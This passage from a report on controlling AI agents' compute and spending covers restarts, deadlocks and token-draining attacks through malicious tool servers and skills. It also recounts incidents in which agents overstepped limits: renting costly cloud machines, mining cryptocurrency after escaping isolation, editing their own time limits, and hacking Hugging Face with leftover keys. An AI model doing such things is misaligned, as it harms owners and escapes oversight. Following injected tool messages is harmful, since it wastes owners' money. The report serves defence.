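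The theorem assumes that attempts are independent, restarting has no overhead, and total time is unlimited. The last assumption fails for an agent with a budget, because each abandoned attempt leaves less of the budget for the next.

### Restarts in tests with coding agents

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, tested restarts on real bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. On seven bugs, they ran GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash five times each with a limit of 30 model calls, and checked after every action whether the bug was fixed. They then calculated what would have happened with other cutoffs.

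| Method | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt of up to 30 calls | 82.9% | 68.6% |
| Restart after 16 calls | 85.1% | 26.3% |
| Luby sequences | 45.7% to 67.4% | 0% |

Luna usually fixed a bug within 12 calls, while DeepSeek often needed more than 20, so the same cutoff slightly improved Luna's results and made DeepSeek's much worse. Luna's gain came from a single failed attempt at one bug and didn't reappear on 12 new bugs. The Luby sequences did badly because their attempts were too short to fix most bugs, and the budget ran out before longer attempts came up.

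Whether restarting helps depends on how often fresh attempts succeed, as well as on how accurate the alarm is. Jain and Vedam give an example in which half of all runs would succeed if left alone, and an alarm flags 90% of the failing runs and 10% of the succeeding ones. Out of 100 runs, the alarm stops 45 that would have failed and 5 that would have succeeded. If fresh attempts succeed 80% of the time, restarting gains 36 successes and loses 1, a net gain of 35. If fresh attempts never succeed, restarting on the same alarm loses 5. Before switching on automatic restarts, an operator should therefore measure how often a fresh attempt succeeds with the budget that remains.

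Real alarms are usually worse than this one. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents built on three open models. Given one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, their best predictors picked the successful one about half the time after 20,000 tokens, as guessing would. They did somewhat better when comparing attempts at different tasks, because some tasks are harder. An alarm can therefore look accurate overall while recognising only hard tasks, where a fresh attempt is also likely to fail.

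With a total budget of 75,000 tokens, restarting the lowest-scoring half of runs at 20,000 tokens reduced the success rate by 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points. Letting runs continue gave more successes for fewer tokens in 216 of 224 combinations of agent, budget and threshold. Newer agents may leave clearer early signs, but a restart policy still needs evidence that it helps.

Restarting works better when the new attempt can use the old one's work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to stop runs that seemed likely to fail. The replacement agent started with a fresh context but could inspect the old agent's code changes and decide whether to apply them. This raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting without the old changes raised it only to 66.8%. Both kinds of restart came with a fresh budget, so nearly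 all the gain came from access to the old changes. At the setting that produced this gain, the small model also stopped about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. That would not be worthwhile if the replacements had to share the old budget.

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) argues for the fresh context on the grounds that a failed attempt left in the context makes further errors more likely. But a fresh context isn't always enough. Jain and Vedam tried it on four bugs that Luna could hardly ever fix, keeping all the old agent's edits in place. None of the 20 treated runs succeeded, compared with 1 of 20 untreated runs, and the treated runs cost 57% more on average. Having to build on bad edits may have hurt the new attempts, but the bugs were so hard for Luna that any restart was unlikely to help much.

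### Restarting without doing things twice

These experiments could restore the code to its original state before each attempt, but an agent that sends emails or pays bills can't undo those actions. If an agent crashes after sending 180 of 300 invoices and starts again from the beginning, 180 customers get a second invoice.

A log of completed work helps, but a crash can leave it wrong by one entry. If the agent records each invoice after sending it, a crash between the two steps leads to one duplicate, and if it records the invoice first, one customer gets none. The usual solution is to give every invoice a unique number and have the receiving service ignore numbers it has already processed. The agent can then safely retry whenever it is unsure. Programmers call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. If the service can't recognise duplicates, the agent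 should check an outside record, such as the folder of sent mail, before trying again. A payment request that timed out needs the same care, because the payment may have gone through.

For long runs, the harness can save checkpoints, which are copies of the work and the agent's notes from which a new run can continue. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely loses work. If saving takes s minutes, crashes occur every M minutes on average, and the harness saves every t minutes, the share of time lost is roughly

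s/t + t/(2M),

since a crash destroys half an interval's work on average. The loss is smallest when t is the square root of 2sM. With one minute per save and a crash every eight hours, that means saving about every 31 minutes and losing 6.5% of the time.

A checkpoint can also preserve the cause of the stall. If the agent got stuck because of a false conclusion in its notes, restoring those notes will probably make it stuck again. A hostile input that caused the stall will still be in the restored state. Keeping several checkpoints lets the harness restore an earlier one after each failed restart.

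Before starting a replacement, the harness should cancel the old run's passwords and access keys, in case the old run is only slow. The forced crashes in Isis have the same purpose. The number of restarts also needs a limit, and all restarts should draw on one budget, because otherwise the watchdog can cause a runaway.

### Agents waiting on each other

A group of agents can stall while every one of them is healthy. Suppose a coding agent is waiting for a reviewer to approve its change, and the reviewer is waiting for the coding agent to post its test results. Both send heartbeats, neither repeats an action, and both are within budget, but they are deadlocked, so neither will ever proceed.

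A deadlock over shared resources can occur only when four conditions hold at once: only one agent can use a resource at a time, agents keep what they hold while they wait for more, nobody can take it from them, and the agents wait on each other in a circle. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the deadlock.

Budget reservations can meet all four. Suppose a main agent reserves $6 of a shared $10 for its whole task, then starts a sub-agent whose first call must reserve $5. Only $4 is left, so the sub-agent waits for the main agent to release some money, while the main agent waits for the sub-agent's answer. Paying for the sub-agent out of the main agent's $6 removes the circular wait.

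A harness can find such circles by recording which agent is waiting for which, then following the chain from one agent to the next. If the chain returns to an agent already passed, there is a deadlock. This doesn't help when all the other agents are waiting for one that has crashed, because there is no circle. Fischer and colleagues observed the same weakness in the database systems of their time, where a delay in one process could make the whole procedure wait indefinitely.

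A deadline on every wait covers both cases, but two agents that give up and retry at the same moment can block each other again, which turns the deadlock into a livelock. Waiting a random time before each retry makes this unlikely to continue.

A circular wait can also include people. An agent like Ash may wait for its owner's instructions while the owner waits for its report, assuming that silence means the work is going well. A request for instructions should therefore reach the owner as an alert and have its own deadline. If the owner hasn't answered by then, the run should end and return "not done" with the unanswered question.

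## Protecting agents from inputs designed to waste computing

Some runaways and stalls are deliberate. In a resource-exhaustion attack, someone designs an input to make a system waste computing or money. Agents are easy targets because the attacker supplies a little text and the agent's owner pays for every step that follows. Suppose an agent on a 50-step job opens a web page in step 10, and the page contains 100,000 tokens of filler that an attacker added, paying only to host the page. The filler stays in the context for the remaining 40 steps. At Claude Opus 5.5 prices, storing it costs 50 cents and re-reading it 39 times costs another 78 cents, which more than doubles the cost of a run that would otherwise have been about $1.03.

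The agent may still do the job correctly, so the user has no reason to complain and the only sign of the attack is a larger bill. Other attackers may want the job to fail, which happens if the filler uses up the budget before the work is done. A tight cap therefore protects the owner's money but makes it easier for an attacker to stop the work.

### From single replies to chains of tool calls

Inputs designed to waste computing predate agents. An early form was the sponge example, which makes a neural network use more energy and respond more slowly. Later attacks on language models were designed to lengthen replies. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several from 2024 and 2025, such as Engorgio, whose prompts make a model ramble, often off-topic and therefore noticeably. OverThink, from 2025, is harder to spot because it targets reasoning models. The attacker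 hides a decoy problem in a document that the model retrieves, and the model spends reasoning tokens on the decoy before answering the user's question correctly.

These attacks can't use more computing than one reply of the maximum length. Another attack, *Breaking Agents*, made agents repeat actions or take irrelevant ones, but the task often failed, which revealed the attack. Zhou and colleagues found that an attack through the agent's tools could spread over many steps and still let the agent finish its task.

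Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other people's programs. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the attacker controls one tool server but can't change the model, the agent's program or the user's request. The server offers the same functions as before and eventually returns the right result, but first it sends messages telling the agent that the procedure is incomplete and that it must make more calls, each containing a lot of useless text. A search program tried many wordings of these messages and kept those that wasted the most tokens while the task still succeeded.

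The researchers tested six models in a simulator on 464 requests, each of which needed one tool.

| Measure | Normal | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per request, largest increase (Mistral Large) | 87 | 57,255 |
| Output tokens per request, smallest increase (Seed-32B) | 1,298 | 85,037 |
| Energy for one set of requests, largest increase (Llama 3.3 70B) | 5.6 watt-hours | 3,159 watt-hours |
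| Peak use of the memory that holds text in progress | Usually under 1% | 35% to 74% |
| Speed of other work on the same machine, worst case (Qwen3 32B) | 5,093 tokens per second | 1,738 tokens per second |

The paper's headline figure, a 658-fold increase in cost per query, comes from the first row. It counts only output tokens, and it is so high partly because the normal output was so short. At the output price of Opus 5.5, the cost would rise from about 0.2 cents to $1.15. One such query does little harm, but the cost adds up if many people's agents use the tool, and the attacker doesn't have to send any requests. Energy use rose by a factor of about 100 to 560. Other work on the same machine ran at about half its usual speed, so the attack also hurts people who never used the tool.

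The attack worked and the agent still completed the task 76% to 96% of the time, depending on the model and the set of requests. To test monitoring, Zhou and colleagues asked the models to review their own behaviour and had two safety models read the full record. Each method flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The safety models check for harmful content, which the record of a wasteful procedure doesn't contain.

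### Why a cap on each reply does not limit the chain

The tested models could write at most 16,384 tokens per reply. If a cap allows M tokens per reply and the agent replies n times,

maximum output = n × M.

The cap allows a total of 98,304 tokens across six replies. The attack's averages ranged from 57,255 to 90,298 tokens per request, so every reply could stay within the cap while the whole run used hundreds of times the normal amount.

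The input grows even faster, because the harness resends all earlier replies with each call. Replies of full length add

M × n(n − 1)/2

tokens of reading, or 245,760 for six replies. An operator who wants to limit the cost has to limit n as well, or cap the total for the run.

Zhou and colleagues tried capping tokens per session and the number of tool calls. The caps limited how much computing was wasted, but most attacks still succeeded and used as much of the allowance as possible.

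### Clawdrain and a deployed assistant

A simulator leaves out much of what a working agent reads and does. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack on a complete installation of OpenClaw, the harness behind the six agents in *Agents of Chaos*. OpenClaw users can add skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, and can install other people's skills from a public registry with a single command. The Clawdrain skill returns the data the user wanted, but only after several rounds of pointless work disguised as a check required by the data provider. Real services sometimes require several verification steps, so an agent can't easily tell that this check is fake.

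Dong and colleagues tried the attack at three strengths on three commercial models:

| Model | Input tokens, normal request | Input tokens under attack | Cost, normal request | Cost, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 to 218,697 | 1.9 cents | 28.6 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 147,991 to 154,844 | 0.8 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 229,354 to 310,394 | 18.7 cents | $1.01 |

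The attacks increased input by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4. The top of that range may be too high because the comparison is with a typical request, not the same request without the attack. When Dong and colleagues compared a Gemini attack with a matching normal run, the factor was 8.9. The costs are also upper limits because they ignore discounts for cached text, which made up about 90% of Gemini's input in the strongest attack.

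These factors are far below 658, largely because a real assistant reads thousands of tokens of instructions with every request, so its normal usage is much higher. The number of added tokens, between 44,000 and 250,000 per request, is a better guide to the damage.

DeepSeek and Gemini partly countered the attack by writing scripts to produce the useless text. DeepSeek did this soon after starting, and Gemini did it after writing some of the text directly. Gemini's total output never exceeded 1,273 tokens, but each extra step sent the whole context to the model again, which caused most of the cost. A limit on output would therefore have had almost no effect. Claude's most expensive run did not return the right answer.

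Whether a user would notice an attack depends on what the screen shows. A chat window may display every repeated call, while a terminal that shows only progress messages hides them, and a scheduled run may show nothing. The matched Gemini attack added nine model calls and 56 seconds, which an impatient user might well notice.

An ordinary cap on each run would miss most of this. For example, a bad skill might add 250,000 tokens to every run at the company with 1,000 runs a day and a cap of 2 million tokens. The company would then pay up to $1,250 more a day, but only about four more of its good runs a day would reach the cap.

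### What OWASP recommends

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that lists the main software security risks, calls this problem unbounded consumption. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* applies the term to applications that let users run a model excessively and without control. One form is "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the bill of a service that pays by use. The term also covers copying a model by collecting its answers.

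Unbounded consumption was tenth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. It is sixth in the edition OWASP (2026) published in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The higher rank doesn't prove that attacks have become more common. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that three quarters of the ranking comes from a vote among practitioners and the rest comes from a set of 7,714 recorded incidents.

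The 2025 entry recommends 15 measures. Some mainly protect against model theft, but several would also limit waste: limits on input size, request quotas for each user, timeouts, monitoring for unusual consumption, and caps on queued and total actions. Request quotas do little against a tool like Clawdrain, because the victim sends one ordinary request and the waste happens afterwards. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry therefore recommends controls that count tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers, which automatically stop an agent when it crosses a threshold.

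A separate OWASP guide, *Input threats*, recommends capping the tool calls, calls to outside services and steps for each agent and session, with tighter caps for agents that handle untrusted content. It also recommends cumulative limits across a chain of tools. These measures limit the number of replies as well as their length, so they would bound the computing that both attacks could waste. It is harder to save the task once an attack has pushed it to its limit.

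### Bounded Autonomy, step by step

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for agents with well-defined jobs, such as customer service. The agent decides how to do each part of the job, while an ordinary program, called the host, controls progress and spending.

1. The host loads a fixed graph of subtasks, which records what has to happen before what. Here the agent must find the order, confirm that it qualifies for a return, and issue the refund. The agent can change its plan within a subtask but can't add subtasks, so a hostile message can't create new work with a new budget.
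2. The host checks completion itself. To confirm the refund, it looks in the shop's own records and ignores any claim of success from the agent or a tool. The next subtask opens only after this check. The host also replaces the conversation so far with a short set of facts, so filler from one subtask doesn't follow the agent into the next.
3. Each subtask gets a token budget once. Retrying, restarting or making a new plan doesn't renew it.
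4. Every model and tool call goes through a gateway, which reserves tokens before each call and settles afterwards. The gateway also limits the size of tool results and the length of each call, and it watches for repeated calls that change nothing.
5. A recovery pool, 10% of the run's total tokens in the tests, pays for interrupted subtasks. The host first works out which actions really took place, then restarts the subtask from the last confirmed state without the suspect content. The whole run gets at most three recovery attempts, and nothing refills the pool.

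The budget in step 3 is based on records of normal runs and has to cover the tokens the gateway reserves for a call, which can exceed the tokens the call uses. Suppose a subtask needs three calls that use 10,000, 12,000 and 14,000 tokens, 36,000 in total. The third call reads 13,000 tokens and writes 1,000, but the gateway must allow for a reply of up to 16,000, so it reserves 29,000. The first two calls have already used 22,000, so the subtask needs a budget of 51,000 to finish. Chen and colleagues calculate this figure for the subtasks in their records, set the budget near the top of the range and add 2%.

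At every moment,

total = tokens used + tokens reserved + unspent subtask budgets + unassigned tokens + recovery pool.

Tokens only move between these categories, so no attack can make the run use more than the total. The separate recovery pool also prevents an attacker from causing interruptions to make the agent use more tokens, which would be possible if each interruption gave it a fresh budget.

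### What the defence saved and what it cost

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on 127 tasks, mostly customer service for airlines, shops, phone companies and banks. They compared it with an agent that followed the same task graph without the checks, budgets or recovery. When there was no attack, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task, both with and without the defence.

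They then attacked both agents in three ways. One attack added filler that stayed in the context, another enlarged a tool's output, and the last returned fake timeout errors. At the highest intensity of each, the results were:

| Attack | Tokens per task, undefended | Reduction with the defence | Task success, undefended | Task success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler in the context, up to four times | 274,700 | 22.5% | 57% | 43% |
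| One oversized tool output | 912,800 | 76.9% | – | 3 points lower |
| Up to four fake timeouts | 218,300 | 5.1% | 43% | 48% |

The defence limited the added token use to a similar level under each attack, but the reductions varied widely because the attacks did very different amounts of damage to the undefended agent. Oversized outputs added about 733,000 tokens per task to the undefended agent's usual consumption and about 31,000 to the defended agent's. Fake timeouts added 39,000 without the defence and 27,000 with it. Filler in the context added 95,000 without the defence and 33,000 with it.

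In that last case, the defence saved no tokens per completed task. Dividing the tokens per task by the success rate gives about 482,000 tokens per completed task without the defence and 495,000 with it. The defended agent used fewer tokens per task because it finished fewer tasks. An operator who cares mainly about finished tasks would have been slightly better off without the defence, although it would still have kept any single task from using far more tokens. Against fake timeouts, the defence reduced the tokens per completed task from 508,000 to 432,000.

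Recovery was essential. Averaged over all intensities, these were the defended agent's success rates with and without it:

| Attack | Without recovery | With recovery | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler in the context | 21% | 58% | 37 points |
| Oversized tool output | 23% | 64% | 41 points |
| Fake timeouts | 31% | 55% | 24 points |

Budgets alone would have kept an attacker from wasting the owner's money, but the attacker would usually still have stopped the work. Recovery prevented much of that and used less than 40% of the pool in each type of attack. It worked least well against fake timeouts, where 59% of the interrupted subtasks eventually finished, compared with 81% after oversized outputs. A single restart usually got rid of an oversized output because it happened at most once per task, but timeouts could recur.

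The results on a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, were similar. The defence cut token use by about 74% against the largest tool outputs, but it lowered task success when each of the three attacks was at its highest intensity.

None of these attacks adapted to the defence. The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* used up whatever allowance it had, and an attacker who learned the size of the subtask budgets could try to stay just below them. The cap on the total would still hold, but the average savings might be smaller. Chen and colleagues also didn't test a tool that prompts the agent to make repeated calls, as in *Beyond Max Tokens* and Clawdrain.

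### When nobody can check the work

The defence depends mainly on whether the host can check independently that a task is complete. For a refund, the host can check the shop's database, whatever the agent or a hostile tool reports. There is no such record for whether a research report is finished, and if the host relied on the agent's opinion, an attacker who could influence the agent could also influence the check. Code falls in between, because tests can confirm some of what a change was supposed to do.

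The fixed graph is a similar restriction because someone has to know the subtasks in advance, which is realistic for returns and flight changes but not for finding the cause of an unfamiliar bug. To set the budgets, Chen and colleagues also needed normal runs, which they collected separately for each model and kind of task. They assume that the agent can't get around the gateway, that the provider enforces limits on output and reports usage correctly, and that nobody has broken into the host. An agent with an unrestricted command line could get around the gateway.

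Parts of the design are useful on their own. The design saved the most against oversized tool outputs, and any harness can limit how much of a tool's output enters the context. The harness should tell the agent clearly that output is missing and how to get more. A brief note may not be enough, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was given one and still answered only the 49 items it could see.

A harness can also track each tool's token use separately. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's tool use with normal behaviour, and Dong and colleagues want controls on the cumulative effect of each skill. If a tool normally accounts for 5,000 tokens of a run, including the re-reading of its results, the harness could disable it at 20,000, remove its results from the context and let the agent continue. This would sometimes block a legitimate tool doing an unusually long job, so the threshold should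 be based on that tool's past use. An attacker could still waste up to 15,000 tokens in each run, but for the company with 1,000 runs a day that would cost $75 a day instead of $1,250.

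## Agents that take resources nobody granted

A budget limits only the resources it counts, and an agent with a command line, a cloud key or a stored payment card can often reach others. For example, a cap on a tool's tokens does not stop the agent from renting a server with its owner's cloud account. In the documented cases, agents have run up cloud bills, used processors meant for other work, and entered systems they had no permission to use.

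### A $6,531 index of a hobby network

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise the techniques that run the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an agent posting as JertLinc3522 asked DN42's administrators to register it. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the request. The agent's user wanted it to join and index the network by the following week, when its key to Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), would expire. The agent said its instructions didn't allow it to write code in repositories, so it asked an administrator to create the registration files. Participants told it to read the guide and ask its owner for permission.

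The agent later submitted its own registration and set up machines on AWS. Its operator shut it down after 24 hours and received a bill of $6,531.30. If all the charges built up in that time, the agent was spending about $272 an hour. The key's expiry date limited how long the agent could spend money but not how fast. At $272 an hour, a full week would have cost about $45,700.

The operator had given the agent the key, so the access was authorised, but the amount it spent probably wasn't, since few people would knowingly pay $6,531 to index a hobby network. The instruction was also open-ended. Lan Tian discusses how long it would take to scan fd00::/8, a block of 2^120 addresses for private networks. At a billion addresses a second, a full scan would take about 42 billion billion years, so an agent that tried to cover the whole block would always have a use for another machine. DN42 participants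 who scan the network usually announce it, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate of requests. An instruction that set a maximum rate would also have limited how many machines the agent needed.

Other people may have caused part of the bill, which would make the case partly a resource-exhaustion attack. Lan Tian describes wasting the agent's outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for, and trying to catch it in tarpits (traps that keep automated visitors busy). Lan Tian also had to deduce what the operator intended, and one participant suspected at first that the request was a scam written by a person. Without the operator's full instructions and the agent's log, we can't tell whether the agent exceeded its instructions or followed them too literally.

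### Training computers that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of ROME, an agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred in several runs, and the firewall's timestamps matched times when the agent was running code. In the logs, the developers found that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

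The developers found that GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, were mining cryptocurrency instead of doing their assigned work. The agent had also bypassed the restrictions meant to isolate it. Its tasks did not include mining or require it. The developers say the mining raised their costs, but their account gives no figure for the computing time or money lost.

It is unclear which model did the mining. *Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. This suggests that ROME did it. But the paper describes the mining in a part about collecting training data, and stronger models, including Claude and a large Qwen model, produced some of that data, so one of them may have been responsible.

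The agent might also have run someone else's mining program without recognising it. The developers drew tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and such code can contain a hidden miner. They write that the agent acted "proactively", but an outsider would need to see the commands to rule out a hidden miner. The title of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) suggests that the agent had a plan. The developers' phrase, "instrumental side effects", could mean either useful steps towards a goal or accidental by-products.

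The firewall caught the mining because it monitored network traffic, which the mining program needed. A spending cap would not have caught it, because the team was already paying for the GPUs.

### A time limit the agent could edit

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners reported milder incidents in 2024 with The AI Scientist, a program that used language models to run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the program sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one run, it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a person intervened. In another, it saved a checkpoint at every update and used nearly a terabyte of storage.

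The developers gave these as examples and didn't say how often such behavior occurred. A drive to acquire resources is a poor explanation for the change to the time limit. Human programmers often raise a limit when a job runs out of time, and the program could edit the code that set this one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents had been assigned cybersecurity tests, and they got past several safeguards to look for ways to pass the tests.

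OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI published its own account and asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside analysis. That analysis covered only 7 to 13 July, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI for events before and after that week.

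The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classifies the case as "unauthorized resource acquisition" because the agents had no legitimate reason to reach the open internet or Hugging Face's servers. The agents acquired access, which a budget in tokens or dollars doesn't measure.

### How METR chose its 44 cases

Neither four cases nor the longest public list, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, can show how common this behaviour is. By June 2026, the list contained 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR began it for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

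| Source | Cases | How METR chose them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' abilities | 18 | The most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating |
| Public documents | 24 | An AI agent searched for incidents, and METR kept those with enough detail |
| Companies in the assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models. This probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how badly its models behave. The list covers every kind of overreach, including cheating on tests, so it doesn't measure how often agents take resources. The DN42 case might not qualify, because the user may have wanted the agent to rent machines.

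METR found that in 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived someone. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. But an agent that successfully hid its actions would be unlikely to appear on the list, and METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

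### Drive, task, instruction or permission

An agent that takes extra resources may have learned to seek them during training. It may also need them for its task, which would fit the theory that resources help with almost any goal. Its instructions may not set a limit, or its permissions may let it take resources its owner never meant to offer. These explanations can all apply to one case, but repeating the run with one change at a time could help separate them.

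| Explanation | Change to the run | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A learned drive for resources | Supply everything the task needs | The agent still takes more |
| An ordinary step towards the task | Supply everything the task needs | The agent takes no more |
| A vague instruction | State the maximum amount | The agent stays below it |
| Loose permissions | Refuse the extra resource clearly | The agent accepts the refusal and works with what it has |

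*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compared a base model, a version trained on a task and a version trained for safety, testing each with restricted and with expanded permission. On the training task, the task-trained version broke the restriction in all 48 attempts and the safety-trained version in none. On a different task, the base model broke it in 29 of 48 attempts, the task-trained version in 36 and the safety-trained version in 27.

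Training can therefore teach a model to ignore a limit, and the behavior seems to carry over to other tasks. The safety training carried over less well, since the safety-trained version did about as badly as the base model on the new task. The two trained versions differed by 18.8 percentage points, but with so few attempts the true gap could plausibly be from 2 to 35 points.

None of the four cases comes with a full set of such tests. The DN42 agent initially respected the one restriction it mentioned, on writing code, which is mild evidence that it would also have respected a stated spending limit. A vague instruction and loose permissions are enough to explain the bill. The ROME developers' statement that the tasks didn't require mining is evidence that mining wasn't an ordinary step in the work. It doesn't establish that the agent had a drive to acquire resources, because a miner hidden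 in the outside code would fit the statement equally well. Rerunning the tasks without the outside code would be a useful test.

The Hugging Face case has the best evidence. OpenAI says that the agents were trying to complete their tests. Axios reports that OpenAI's investigation also found that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour, as agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport blames the developers instead, saying that companies connect simple agent loops to powerful tools and leave them unsupervised. Newport also warns against treating a model's written reasoning as proof of a motive, since it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

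Readers who replied to Newport objected that the agents had pursued their goals persistently and intelligently. One reader quoted passages from OpenAI's report that make both views plausible. In May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files and the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to get online, and a few days later another agent left a note asking others to upload a file it lacked. OpenAI had also trained the model most involved in the July attack to be persistent and to work with other agents.

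The evidence therefore suggests that the agents took access as a step towards their assigned task, after training that rewarded not giving up. Loose permissions made this possible. Giving the agents a way to honestly report "not done" might have removed some of the pressure, though nobody has published a test of that.

### Limits on the account

The remedies don't depend on which explanation is right. A quota on the cloud account applies whether the agent has a goal of getting more machines or merely misunderstands its job. AWS, for example, limits how many processor cores an account can rent on demand. DevToCash's *Build an AWS Service Quota Agent* (2026), a how-to guide, describes an agent that tracks such limits and can request increases, but only with approval and up to a fixed maximum. An agent that could raise its own quota could get around the limit, as The AI Scientist could with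 its time limit.

The most that machines can cost under a quota is

cores allowed × price per core per hour × hours until someone stops them.

With a quota of 64 cores at 5 cents per core-hour, an agent can spend at most $76.80 a day in one region. AWS applies the quota to each region separately, so an agent that can use 20 regions could spend $1,536 a day. The operator should block the regions that the work doesn't need.

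A quota on cores also doesn't limit network traffic. If outgoing traffic costs 9 cents per gigabyte, one machine sending a gigabit per second sends 10,800 gigabytes a day at a cost of $972, many times the cost of the machine itself. Each resource that can grow needs its own limit, with a spending cap on the whole account as a backstop. Kelly (2026), in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*, reports new controls for Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models. Limits on model use don't cover the servers an agent rents, which need a separate limit.

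### Payments and approvals

An agent shouldn't hold a reusable payment card or an unrestricted, reusable cloud key. A separate program can make each purchase, or issue a card number that works once, for one seller and one amount. A single-use card for $50 limits an ordinary purchase to $50. If a cloud service bills after use, though, the total can exceed $50 and the owner may still owe the difference, so the agent shouldn't be able to open such accounts.

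Renting a new machine should require approval, and the request should state the hourly price, the purpose and the shutdown time. Asking a person to approve every small machine would cause idle stalls, so the operator could let a program approve machines costing up to $2 an hour in total, for up to four hours a day. This limits spending without a person's approval to $8 a day. The $2 limit has to apply to all the machines together, since an agent could otherwise rent a hundred small ones one by one. If nobody answers a larger request by its deadline, the agent should continue with what it has or return "not done".

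### An inventory of what a run has started

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop what it started, as Ash's background scripts showed. The harness therefore needs an inventory of every process, scheduled job, sub-agent, rented machine, storage volume and access key that belongs to a run. The program that creates each item should add it to the list, because an agent may forget an item or report it wrongly. To shut down a run, the operator can then work in this order:

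1. Cancel the run's access keys and payment methods, so that it can't start anything new.
2. Stop its scheduled jobs and sub-agents, which might otherwise restart the rest.
3. Stop its remaining processes and rented machines.
4. Save any useful results and delete storage that nobody needs.
5. Compare the inventory with the provider's own list of active resources, and investigate anything that appears on only one of them.

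Another reason to cancel the keys first is that a later agent may find and use them. Axios reports that an internal OpenAI model found key material left over from earlier agents' activity and used it to give itself administrator access.

An inventory of machines alone would not have revealed the mining in the ROME case, because the mining ran on the project's own GPUs. The operator also needs to know which processes are using each machine and whether that use matches the job's progress. A GPU that is fully busy while training has slowed is worth investigating.

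Every item can also have an expiry time, which the harness extends only while the run is healthy. If the harness crashes, the machines then shut down on their own instead of running up charges for days. The harness should save a checkpoint before the time runs out, in case the job was only slow. With an expiry time of four hours, forgetting a machine that costs $3 an hour adds at most $12 to the bill.

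## Who sets the limits and who pays when they fail

A four-hour expiry time on a rented machine works only if somebody sets it, and if the machine is forgotten, somebody still has to pay for it until it expires. The developer of a run, the team that wants the result, the team's company, the computing provider and the government can all set limits. They observe different things, act at different speeds and have different reasons to stop an agent.

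| Who sets the limit | What they can observe | How fast the limit can act | Reason to stop consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the run | Every action and, with a good test, progress | Before each call | Wants the task finished, and may not pay the bill |
| Team | What the result is worth | Minutes if someone is watching, otherwise the next working day | Has a budget, but also a deadline |
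| Company | Spending by each employee and tool | Seconds with a gateway, weeks with invoices | Pays the bill |
| Model or cloud provider | Use of its own service | Seconds to about a day | Earns from consumption, but can lose customers |
| State | Large data centres and whatever companies must report | Months or years to make a rule | Public safety, rarely one company's bill |

The people who can best judge whether a run is worth continuing often don't pay for it, while those who pay mostly see totals.

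### Limits close to the work

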